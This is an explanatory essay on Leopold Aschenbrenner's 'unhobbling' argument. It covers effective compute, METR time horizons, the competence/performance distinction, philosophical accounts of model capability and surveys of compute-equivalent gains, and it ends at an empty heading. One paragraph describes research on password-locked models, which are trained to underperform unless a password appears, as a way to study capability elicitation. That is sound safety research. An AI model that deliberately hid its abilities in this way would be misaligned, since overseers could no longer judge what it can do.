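# The unhobbling argument: whether removing constraints from AI models releases general ability

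## The unhobbling argument and the terms it uses

The unhobbling argument is the claim that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have much more ability than they show, and that fairly cheap changes to how people train, equip and run them will bring it out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named the idea in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used it to support a forecast that AI systems would be able to do the work of remote employees by the end of 2027. If he is right, chatbots need little further development to become general workers; otherwise, each kind of work may need its own training and engineering.

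Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and by September 2024 had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice for a public conversation with him, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). By AGI he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. Some of his plainest statements of the argument and of his doubts about it come from an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* on the day the essays came out.

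### Three sources of progress

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. This makes it awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. All later training is called post-training.

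Aschenbrenner attributes the progress between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling". He measures the first two in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. He estimates that training compute grew by about half an OOM a year and that better algorithms added about another half each year. He calls the total "effective compute". GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 OOMs more of it than GPT-2, and he compares the improvement to going from roughly a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He expected another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, which is a factor of 100,000.

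Unhobbling is the third part. More efficient algorithms give a better base model for the same computation, while unhobbling covers changes made on top of a base model to get more out of it. Aschenbrenner calls this the "hardest to quantify" of the three. This matters because much of the essay's persuasive force comes from straight lines on graphs, and it has no such line for unhobbling. Scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size, data and compute to its error, hold for predicting the next token, and Patel asked in the interview why anyone should be able to use them to predict when the other limits will be overcome. Aschenbrenner replied that "the hobblings are just a separate thing". He thought their effects would look huge on a graph of effective compute, but he did not offer a trend for them.

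### The gains he counted

Aschenbrenner begins by comparing language models to a person who has to answer mathematics problems with the first thing that comes to mind. That person would fail at all but the easiest problems, and until recently people had language models do mathematics the same way. This changed with chain of thought, in which a model writes out a series of intermediate steps before its answer. At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one. He credits the technique with the equivalent of more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.

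Aschenbrenner lists five other gains, two of which are forms of post-training. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind the raters prefer. RLHF turned base models into usable chatbots. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, where raters liked a small model with RLHF about as well as a model more than a hundred times larger without it. The second is the set of later post-training improvements that OpenAI's John Schulman credited for GPT-4's progress after its release. GPT-4's score rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

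The remaining three change the software around a model or how much text it can take in. Tools are programs a model can use, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools, keeps its notes and controls what happens next. In one scaffold Aschenbrenner describes, one model draws up a plan, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them. He cites large gains from scaffolds on two coding tests. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 at release and more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

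He bases the combined size of these gains on a survey and on results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The survey was by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that many such techniques improve performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. He concludes that unhobbling has been at least roughly as important as growth in compute or gains in efficiency.

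The list includes different kinds of change. Asking for a chain of thought leaves the model's parameters as they are, whereas RLHF alters them. A calculator does sums that the model might never get right alone, and a longer context window can supply facts it never had. Aschenbrenner's definition covers all of these, since it includes "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". A latent capability is an ability that a model is said to have but does not show under its present conditions. "Unhobbling" can therefore mean either releasing a latent ability or supplying a missing one.

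### From chatbot to coworker

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought that models were "still incredibly hobbled". He named five limits:

- They had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, apart from a few separate tools.
- They mostly did not think before answering, so an essay from ChatGPT was like a person's first stream of consciousness.
- They could mostly manage only short exchanges. Nobody could send one away for a week to research a problem, consult people and come back with a report or finished code.
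- They were not personalised. A model knew little about its user or the user's company beyond a short prompt.

Three ingredients, he argued, would get past these limits and turn a chatbot into something like a coworker.

One constraint is the lack of onboarding. *Situational Awareness* compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents, met the team or looked at the code, but who will be quite useful in a month. On this account, the model lacks information more than skill. Very long context windows might supply that information, because an employer could load its documents, messages and code into them.

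Another is test-time compute, meaning computation used while answering rather than in training. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens correspond to months. He calls the unused range an "overhang" and thinks that being able to use it could help as much as a very large increase in training.

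Models at the time could not use that range, because after a while they strayed from the task or got stuck. He thought they needed an outer loop of planning, checking and revising, which he likened to System II, a common name for slow, deliberate thought. A driver on a familiar road runs on autopilot, but on reaching an unfamiliar construction zone asks the passenger to be quiet for a moment to concentrate. He told Patel that scaling improves the autopilot and might eventually produce reliable agents alone, but that teaching models the deliberate mode would be quicker. He said this might not be hard, because there are "only a few extra tokens to learn", such as those a model uses to mark a mistake or begin a plan.

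The last ingredient, and in his view the most straightforward, is using a computer. ChatGPT was like a person in an isolated box who could communicate only by text. Developers would give models that handle both images and text access to a computer, rather than adding tools one at a time. The models would operate it as a person does, using email, video calls, shared documents and ordinary software.

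### Measuring the length of a task

When Aschenbrenner wrote about "long-horizon" work, the field had no common measure of it. The following year, METR researchers proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

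The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t))),

where p is the model's chance of success, and METR chooses a and b to fit that model's record. The chance equals one half when a = b·log t, so the horizon is the value of t for which log t = a/b.

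The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of people new to the project. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. A horizon also does not imply even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. METR tests each model with a scaffold it has picked for that model, so the horizon alone does not show how much each contributed to the result.

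In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

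### The argument in steps

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Pretraining gives a model broad abilities, because predicting text well requires rich internal representations of the world that the text describes.
2. More effective compute strengthens these abilities at a fairly steady rate, and will probably go on doing so through 2027.
3. The usual ways of training and using models leave much of this ability idle.
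4. Inexpensive changes have already lifted several such limits, with large gains.
5. For long, independent work, the model "already has most of the raw capabilities" and needs only a few extra skills to put them together.
6. Developers can supply those skills, along with onboarding and computer use, within a few years.
7. Therefore AI systems will be able to do most jobs that people can do remotely, plausibly by the end of 2027.

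The argument depends on step 5, which the earlier gains do not establish. Chain of thought took models from instant answers to a few minutes' worth of steps, but that alone does not show that they have the latent ability to do a month's worth. Aschenbrenner also hedges the claim. His sentence begins "In a sense", and just before it he writes that "perhaps" a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough. He is talking there about test-time compute in particular, but he makes the same kind of claim about models in general when he writes that their raw intelligence is mostly there.

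He believes it mainly because of pretraining. He told Patel that a model that has learned to predict text starts with a "raw bundle of capabilities", and that RLHF had already turned such a bundle into a good chatbot. Robotics had no comparable head start. He also compared models to students. Small children need teachers, while a good college student can learn alone, and he thought models were just reaching the point where they could begin to do the same.

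Patel doubted that this would be an easy win. He said the internet is full of text that helps a model answer questions, but asked where the equivalent is for following a Zoom call or working out a team's project from its messages. He added that evolution took a long time to produce deliberate thought and that few animals have it. When Aschenbrenner pointed to GPT-4's gains since release, Patel answered that it had got better at the same kind of chat without becoming more of an agent.

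His most damaging objection was that the list of limits might be incomplete. He said that people shown GPT-4 ten years earlier would have expected it to automate half of all jobs. It had not, which might mean that "there are likely more hobblings behind the scenes", and removing the five limits Aschenbrenner could name might only expose others. Aschenbrenner largely agreed and expected a long tail of such problems, but he thought partly automated AI research would help to clear it within a year or two.

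Aschenbrenner's wording allows two readings of step 5. On the strong reading, the model already has a general ability to do long, independent work, and a suitable prompt, scaffold or short period of training releases it. His talk of "latent" capabilities that developers "unlock" suggests this reading. On the weak reading, an addition that takes little compute or effort produces large gains, but the source of the ability is left open. The addition might teach the model something it could not do before, or software might do the part that the model cannot. The phrase about "extra skills" fits this reading better.

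Both readings can explain a jump in a benchmark score, but they differ over transfer, which is whether a gain found on some tasks or one model also appears on unseen tasks or other models. On the strong reading, an addition releases a general ability, so an improvement that developers find while working on code should also appear in accounting or legal research with little further effort. On the weak reading, the addition supplies the ability itself, so gains should be largest where developers have practised, and new fields may need new practice. A forecast about remote jobs of every kind requires either the strong reading, or the weak reading and developers who can repeat the work in field after field before the end of 2027.

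### His qualifications and his forecast

Note 29 of *Situational Awareness* gives some support to the weak reading. In it, Aschenbrenner explains why models could not yet work alone for long. The internet contains very little text that records a person's complete reasoning over a month on one problem, so training on it did not teach models the skills of long-horizon reasoning and error correction. He writes that getting this capability "will require a new kind of training". It is hard to call a skill latent if the data never taught it. A defender of the strong reading could reply that models already have all the component skills and lack only the habit of combining them. The note does not settle which description is right.

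He was also less sure of the timing than his headline suggests. He told Patel that learning the deliberate mode "won't be trivial" and might take six months to three years. He thought it would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. He said the sign to watch for was whether, a year later, a model could think coherently for a few thousand tokens. In an addendum on why progress should slow after the early 2030s, he remarks that unhobblings "are likely finite". He also allows that the process might stop short, leaving the world with "merely expert chatbots" instead of expert coworkers.

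With those reservations, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He described a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and independently completes large projects that would take a person weeks. He said such systems would be able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, meaning those that people could do remotely. He expected robotics to take longer, and thought that regulation or social choice might slow adoption in medicine and law.

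He expected the economic effects to arrive late and then suddenly. Companies have to reorganize their work to get value from a clever but limited model, and many would not finish before a better one appeared. A drop-in worker would require much less reorganization, so the value businesses got from AI might jump when it came. The date he set is still a year away.

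## What it means for a model to have a capability it does not display

Aschenbrenner credits models with abilities that nobody has seen them use. Such a claim can be true, just as a pianist without a piano still knows how to play. But it can also be too easy to make, because if we can imagine any help we like, we can claim a hidden ability behind almost any failure. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers dealt with both issues long before language models existed, and much of their work applies to models too.

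### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident but knows the past tense of "swim". By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

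Lacking a capability and having it without displaying it both look like failure from the outside, so researchers tell them apart by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that infants know unsupported objects fall, and that they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. The same method can also provide evidence that a capability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened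 the case that chimpanzees lack competence in language.

Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines. Image classifiers, for instance, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of such labels, people chose the classifier's label more often than chance. But other differences remained in a fair test, where nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

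One of Firestone's cases is harder to classify, and it resembles much of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. Many networks, shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, answered "elephant". Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category, and these networks relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could use shape but had not needed to. Yet the researchers had changed the networks by training them on different pictures, whereas the psychologists had changed only the test they gave the infants. The result may show only that such networks can learn to use shape, not that they already could, and post-training raises the same doubt about a model's abilities.

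### What can hide an ability in a language model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". This definition lets them apply the distinction to language models without assuming that the models know things as people do. They complain that AI researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but seldom suspect that a model with a bad score has it. They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can cause a competent model to fail.

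A model may fail a test because the test demands something beyond the ability under study. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) gave 13 open base models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, a more demanding and a less demanding test of each ability. For grammar, the more demanding test asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding one compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. For reasoning, the more demanding test required the model to produce an answer, and the less demanding one compared the probabilities it gave to set answers. Scores were lower on the more demanding tests, especially for small models. The link with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick puzzles. The less demanding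 tests also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that failed the test because of its added demands. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not try it on the closed commercial models of the time.

A model may also fail to display a capability because it does too little computation while answering. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. They count chain of thought as lifting a limit of this kind. They also describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. It had to fill in what was "too big" in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After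 a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds, with no new information, it favoured "glow sticks".

The remaining factor is interference inside the network. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) can develop a general method while answers they memorised earlier still cause errors on new sums. Their scores improve once further training removes the memorised answers.

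What counts as auxiliary is not always obvious. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb's group. Their criterion is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from some other part.

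The same disagreement can arise over Aschenbrenner's coworker. It is more natural to count keeping track of a project for a month as part of an engineer's job than as an auxiliary demand, like holding a pen. If it is an auxiliary demand, a model that loses track might still be a competent engineer. But nobody calls a human engineer incompetent for forgetting a meeting. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether it is fair to overlook such lapses in people while counting them against models, and allows two remedies, either excusing some of the models' errors too or counting the human ones.

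### When a model counts as "trying"

AI researchers define "capability" in several ways, and the definitions conflict on the cases that matter here. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two. Under the first, a model has a capability over a stated range of inputs if it reliably behaves in the right way on them. Under the second, a model has a capability for addition if any circuit inside it can add, even one that is never active. The second definition covers unused abilities, but it also credits a model with skills that no user could ever reach. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that standard, an ability that appears only after reinforcement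 learning was absent before, and much of Aschenbrenner's list adds abilities rather than releasing existing ones.

In the most developed account, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) hold that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, under which the model's output reliably succeeds across many examples of the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

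The "if" clause is meant to rule out coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in poor condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he has not shown that he can detect a forgery.

They define trying by behaviour, so they don't have to suppose that a model has intentions. An output is directed at a task if it changes when a relevant part of the input changes and stays the same when an irrelevant part changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer will change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything would also get the sum right, but its answer would not change with the numbers.

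Harding and Sharadin's account distinguishes between several of the gains Aschenbrenner lists. They think that RLHF mostly changes what a model tries to do, while chain of thought changes how often it succeeds when it tries. RLHF makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech, for example, but leaves the ability in place. Because they identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt as a background condition, a model that succeeds only with a chain of thought already had the capability before it was prompted to produce one. On their view, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) produces a new model, but if very little fine-tuning is enough, they regard that as indirect evidence that the original had the ability. They also suggest that adding a sufficiently elaborate scaffold amounts to creating a new model, in which case the success belongs to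 the combination of model and scaffold.

Reliability needs a standard too, because the same average score can come from very different records. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which two models attempt ten tasks four times each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The other solves nine of the tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. The two could have the same average score. The second model has the wider range of abilities, but it would be the worse choice for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

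The notion of trying is easiest to apply to short answers. Suppose a model writes good code for an hour, then drifts off and starts repeating itself. A believer in hidden ability can say that the failure does not count because the output is no longer directed at the task, while a sceptic can say that the model tried to finish the project and failed. On long work, staying directed at the goal is much of the ability in question, and excusing every lapse as a failure to try would make the claim of ability impossible to refute. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of examples. They also consider a model that would succeed if it tried but can never be brought to try. They suggest that their account might be amended to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which depends on how probable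 the model makes that action. A model that will almost never return to its plan after an error would fail this requirement, however good the plan.

### What successes and failures prove

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out, in discussing OpenAI's GPT-3, that samples of a model's output can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent. People who test models still rely on this point. A bad answer may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or an unsuitable method of choosing the words in the output. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described an extreme case in which the temperature (the setting for randomness) is zero, so the model gives the same answer every time. If that answer is wrong, the model will look completely incapable, even if raising the temperature and ranking the results would find the right answer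 almost every time.

A run of failures can be weak evidence that a model is unable to solve a problem. If the model has probability p of solving it on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a success rate of about 2.3% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 128 of 128 attempts. Those failures also don't show how the model would do with other prompts. This is why researchers often take pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, as evidence of latent ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates problems that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves with at least some chosen probability, and leaves a region between them. Much of the argument about latent ability concerns that region. A rare success there may be enough for a mathematician who can test each attempt with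 a proof checker, but not for a manager who receives only one report and has to trust it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one success does not establish a capability, because the model may have been lucky or may have seen the answer in training. Harding and Sharadin give the extreme example of a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any text, including a correct proof, but it has almost no abilities. A good output is strong evidence of a capability only if luck, memorization and outside help are unlikely to explain it.

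Researchers can be sure that a model has a hidden ability when they have hidden it themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. A model can therefore have an ability it does not display, and that ability can be recovered with little training. The result does not show whether ordinary models, in which nobody has deliberately hidden an ability, also have hidden ones.

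### The problem of triviality

A claim that a model has a latent ability is useful only if it limits the help the model may receive. If any help were allowed, every system would have every ability. A parrot could pass a law exam by repeating answers that someone whispered to it. A program that picks tokens at random could also pass, given enough attempts and a marker who discarded every script except the correct one.

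One way to tell how much of an answer came from the model is to measure how much information about it came from outside. Someone who uses an answer key to pick the best of N attempts supplies at most log₂ N bits. For 128 attempts that is 7 bits, the equivalent of seven yes-or-no answers. Specifying a 20-character answer made up of letters and spaces takes about 95 bits, so most of the information came from the model. A program typing at random would need about 27²⁰ attempts to produce the same answer, and whoever picked it out would have supplied all 95 bits. If the model ranks its own attempts, it gets no outside information about the particular problem.

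The kinds of help developers actually give are harder to measure, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a model multiplies 3,847 by 629 incorrectly when it answers immediately.

- Someone adds "think step by step" to the prompt, and the model reaches the right answer, 2,419,763. Those four words contain no arithmetic, and the same person could have put them in front of a question about contract law. The method and the working both came from the model.
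- Someone gives it a calculator. The model still has to recognise a multiplication and enter the right numbers, but the calculator multiplies. The model and the calculator together now have an ability that the model may lack, which is all an accountant needs. It is no evidence that the model can multiply, and the calculator will not help with the contract.
- Someone writes out the method: multiply 3,847 by 600, by 20 and by 9, then add the results. The model has shown that it can follow the instructions and do the smaller sums. The person who wrote the prompt knew how to solve this type of problem, and another type will need another prompt.

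All three might raise a score on a multiplication test by the same amount. Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying does not fully separate them. It rules out a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that copies is not trying to multiply. But a model that follows the written method is trying to multiply, and it will answer correctly when the numbers change. Under their definition it is able to multiply, which is true when someone who knows the method supplies it. To judge whether a model will manage in a job that nobody has broken down for it, we have to subtract that person's contribution from the score.

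François Chollet built this deduction into a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. A chess program plays brilliantly because its programmers and a great deal of computation made it good at chess, and it can do nothing else. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights he gives to the value of each task and the level of skill reached, the contribution of a task has the form

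generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The numerator is large when the situations in the test differ greatly from those in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, including whatever its developers put there, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet is most interested in situations that are new to both the system and its developers, because a test of situations the developers anticipated may measure their foresight.

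On this account, a scaffold that someone designs after studying a benchmark raises the score and the priors together, so intelligence may not have increased. ARC Prize applies the same reasoning in its rules on scaffolds for the benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper. Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real language model, because that would require measuring how much relevant information its trillions of training tokens contained. A defender of Aschenbrenner may also object that employers pay for skill, however a worker acquired it. That objection is fair for routine work but weaker for the drop-in worker, who would have to learn new skills quickly at each company.

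### Whether there is one general ability to release

Some philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that a model could have in reserve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI progresses along a single path from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them against each other, so two equally reasonable weighting schemes could give the same system very different overall scores.

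Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising errors in others, sometimes both within one field. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such scores may go with a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same link in a system with a different structure and history.

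The idea that a model's abilities are separate conflicts with how Aschenbrenner describes models more than with any one of his premises. He compares models to preschoolers and high-schoolers, and in children many abilities do grow together. If a model's abilities are separate, a longer context window might make it a much better programmer without improving its judgment of what a client wants. Each field would then need its own evidence of improvement.

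A defender can answer that the forecast requires breadth, not unity. A model with a thousand unconnected skills could still do most remote jobs, and it would count as highly general under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. A single constraint can also hold back many separate abilities. A lawyer and an engineer have different skills, but both would do poor work if they forgot everything each morning, and curing the forgetting would help both. Finally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a measurable factor underlying performance across many domains would meet part of their criticism. A defender could look for evidence of such a factor in models by checking whether scores rise together across unrelated tasks.

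These answers leave open the possibility that removing constraints releases general ability, but they also mean that stronger evidence is needed to prove it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn boosters against inferring broad ability from one impressive result, and sceptics against inferring its absence from one absurd mistake. Even a large improvement in programming cannot show that the same change has made a model better at everything else.

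### Four tests for a gain

The arguments so far suggest four things to check when a change to a model or its surroundings raises its performance.

How much credit a model deserves for succeeding with help depends most directly on how much information about the task the help contains. The model deserves more credit when it uses a general scaffold, built without knowledge of the tasks, than when it uses one designed for a known benchmark. Task information can come from the prompt, but also from examples, specialised tools and a person choosing among the answers. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) shows how to measure one part of this for models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's success on a task when the model works unaided, when it receives correct answers to the preliminary steps, and when it receives false ones. If success rises sharply with the correct answers, the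 model could do the final step but had been failing at the earlier ones, so the rise does not show that it can do the whole task.

The next kind of evidence is transfer to unseen tasks. Developers should finalize the prompt, scaffold or trained model before trying it on tasks that played no part in its design. Gains on new problems from the same coding benchmark can show that developers did not merely fit the old ones, but gains on a very different task, such as legal research, would be much better evidence of a general ability. A gain limited to programming may still have released an ability to program.

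Testing whether a scaffold also helps other models is less decisive. If it helps several models without adjustment, it probably either removes a limit they share or supplies something they all lack, as a calculator would. Failure is also ambiguous, because different models may need different prompts to show the same ability, as Harding and Sharadin argue. The test is most useful for catching a scaffold that developers have fitted to the quirks of one model and then described as a general advance.

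The last check is whether a weaker model also gains from the help. A large gain can mean that the help supplies the ability, but it can also mean that the original test format was holding the model back. Hu and Frank found that the demands of a test hurt small models most, so these models had the most to gain from an easier format, even one that gave no information about the answer. Comparing the models' final scores as well as their gains helps separate the two explanations. A calculator would bring a weak model and a strong one to nearly the same score in multiplication, provided both could enter the numbers. The prompt "Think step by step" would do little for a model that could not multiply single digits, however long it reasoned.

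## Surveys that convert each improvement into training compute

The gains on Aschenbrenner's list are measured in different units. Chain of thought raises the share of mathematics problems a model solves, RLHF raises the share of answers that people prefer, and a web browser helps with questions of fact. He needed a common unit to compare these gains with each other or with the growth of training runs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had proposed one six months earlier. Aschenbrenner credits this survey to Epoch AI, where one of its four authors worked, and it was his main quantitative support for the size of unhobbling.

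The survey covers "post-training enhancements", which improve a model after its initial training. They include tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

### From a better score to a multiple of compute

Researchers express the improvement from an enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. In principle, they find this factor in four steps.

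1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

The third step is the hardest because it requires a series of models that differ only in compute. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They mostly looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the enhancement's equivalent increase in training compute, since the larger model would have to be even larger to match the smaller one.

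One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, of which the fine-tuning was only about 0.1%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer still scored higher on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests the gain is more than

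(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute, a gain of more than 7. In translation it did not improve significantly, even with a translation tool, so the gain there was 1. All of these figures are for the same model with the same tools. The calculator did the sums, so the figure of 20 does not show that the model had a hidden ability to do arithmetic.

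### What the survey found

Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, but several techniques needed far more compute for each answer. The table gives a selection from Davidson and colleagues.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
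|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Second model choosing among 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
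| InstructGPT | Above 3,900 on following instructions; above 130 on some other language tests; none on many | 0.31% | 1 |

LATS has a model propose several next steps, try them, reflect on what failed and search through the resulting tree of attempts. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 on the coding test, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. LATS used 80 model calls instead of one, because it generated five candidates at each of eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate.

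InstructGPT's figure is almost 400 times as large as the one for LATS, but that doesn't mean it was 400 times as useful. One reason for the difference is that raters judged InstructGPT on the same quality its developers had trained it to improve, a measure Davidson and colleagues call overly optimistic. Another is that the gain depends on how quickly a score rises with training compute. If a score rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement worth g points has a gain of 10^(g/k). Ten points are worth a factor of 10 on a test where k is 10, and a factor of 10,000 on a test where k is 2.5. A huge gain may therefore mean only that more training does little for that score.

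An extreme case in the survey is Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model that its developers fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. They also had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and estimated that the combined gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 on one set of mathematics problems and by 1,200,000 on a harder set. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and blamed the straight-line assumption.

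### Narrow and general gains

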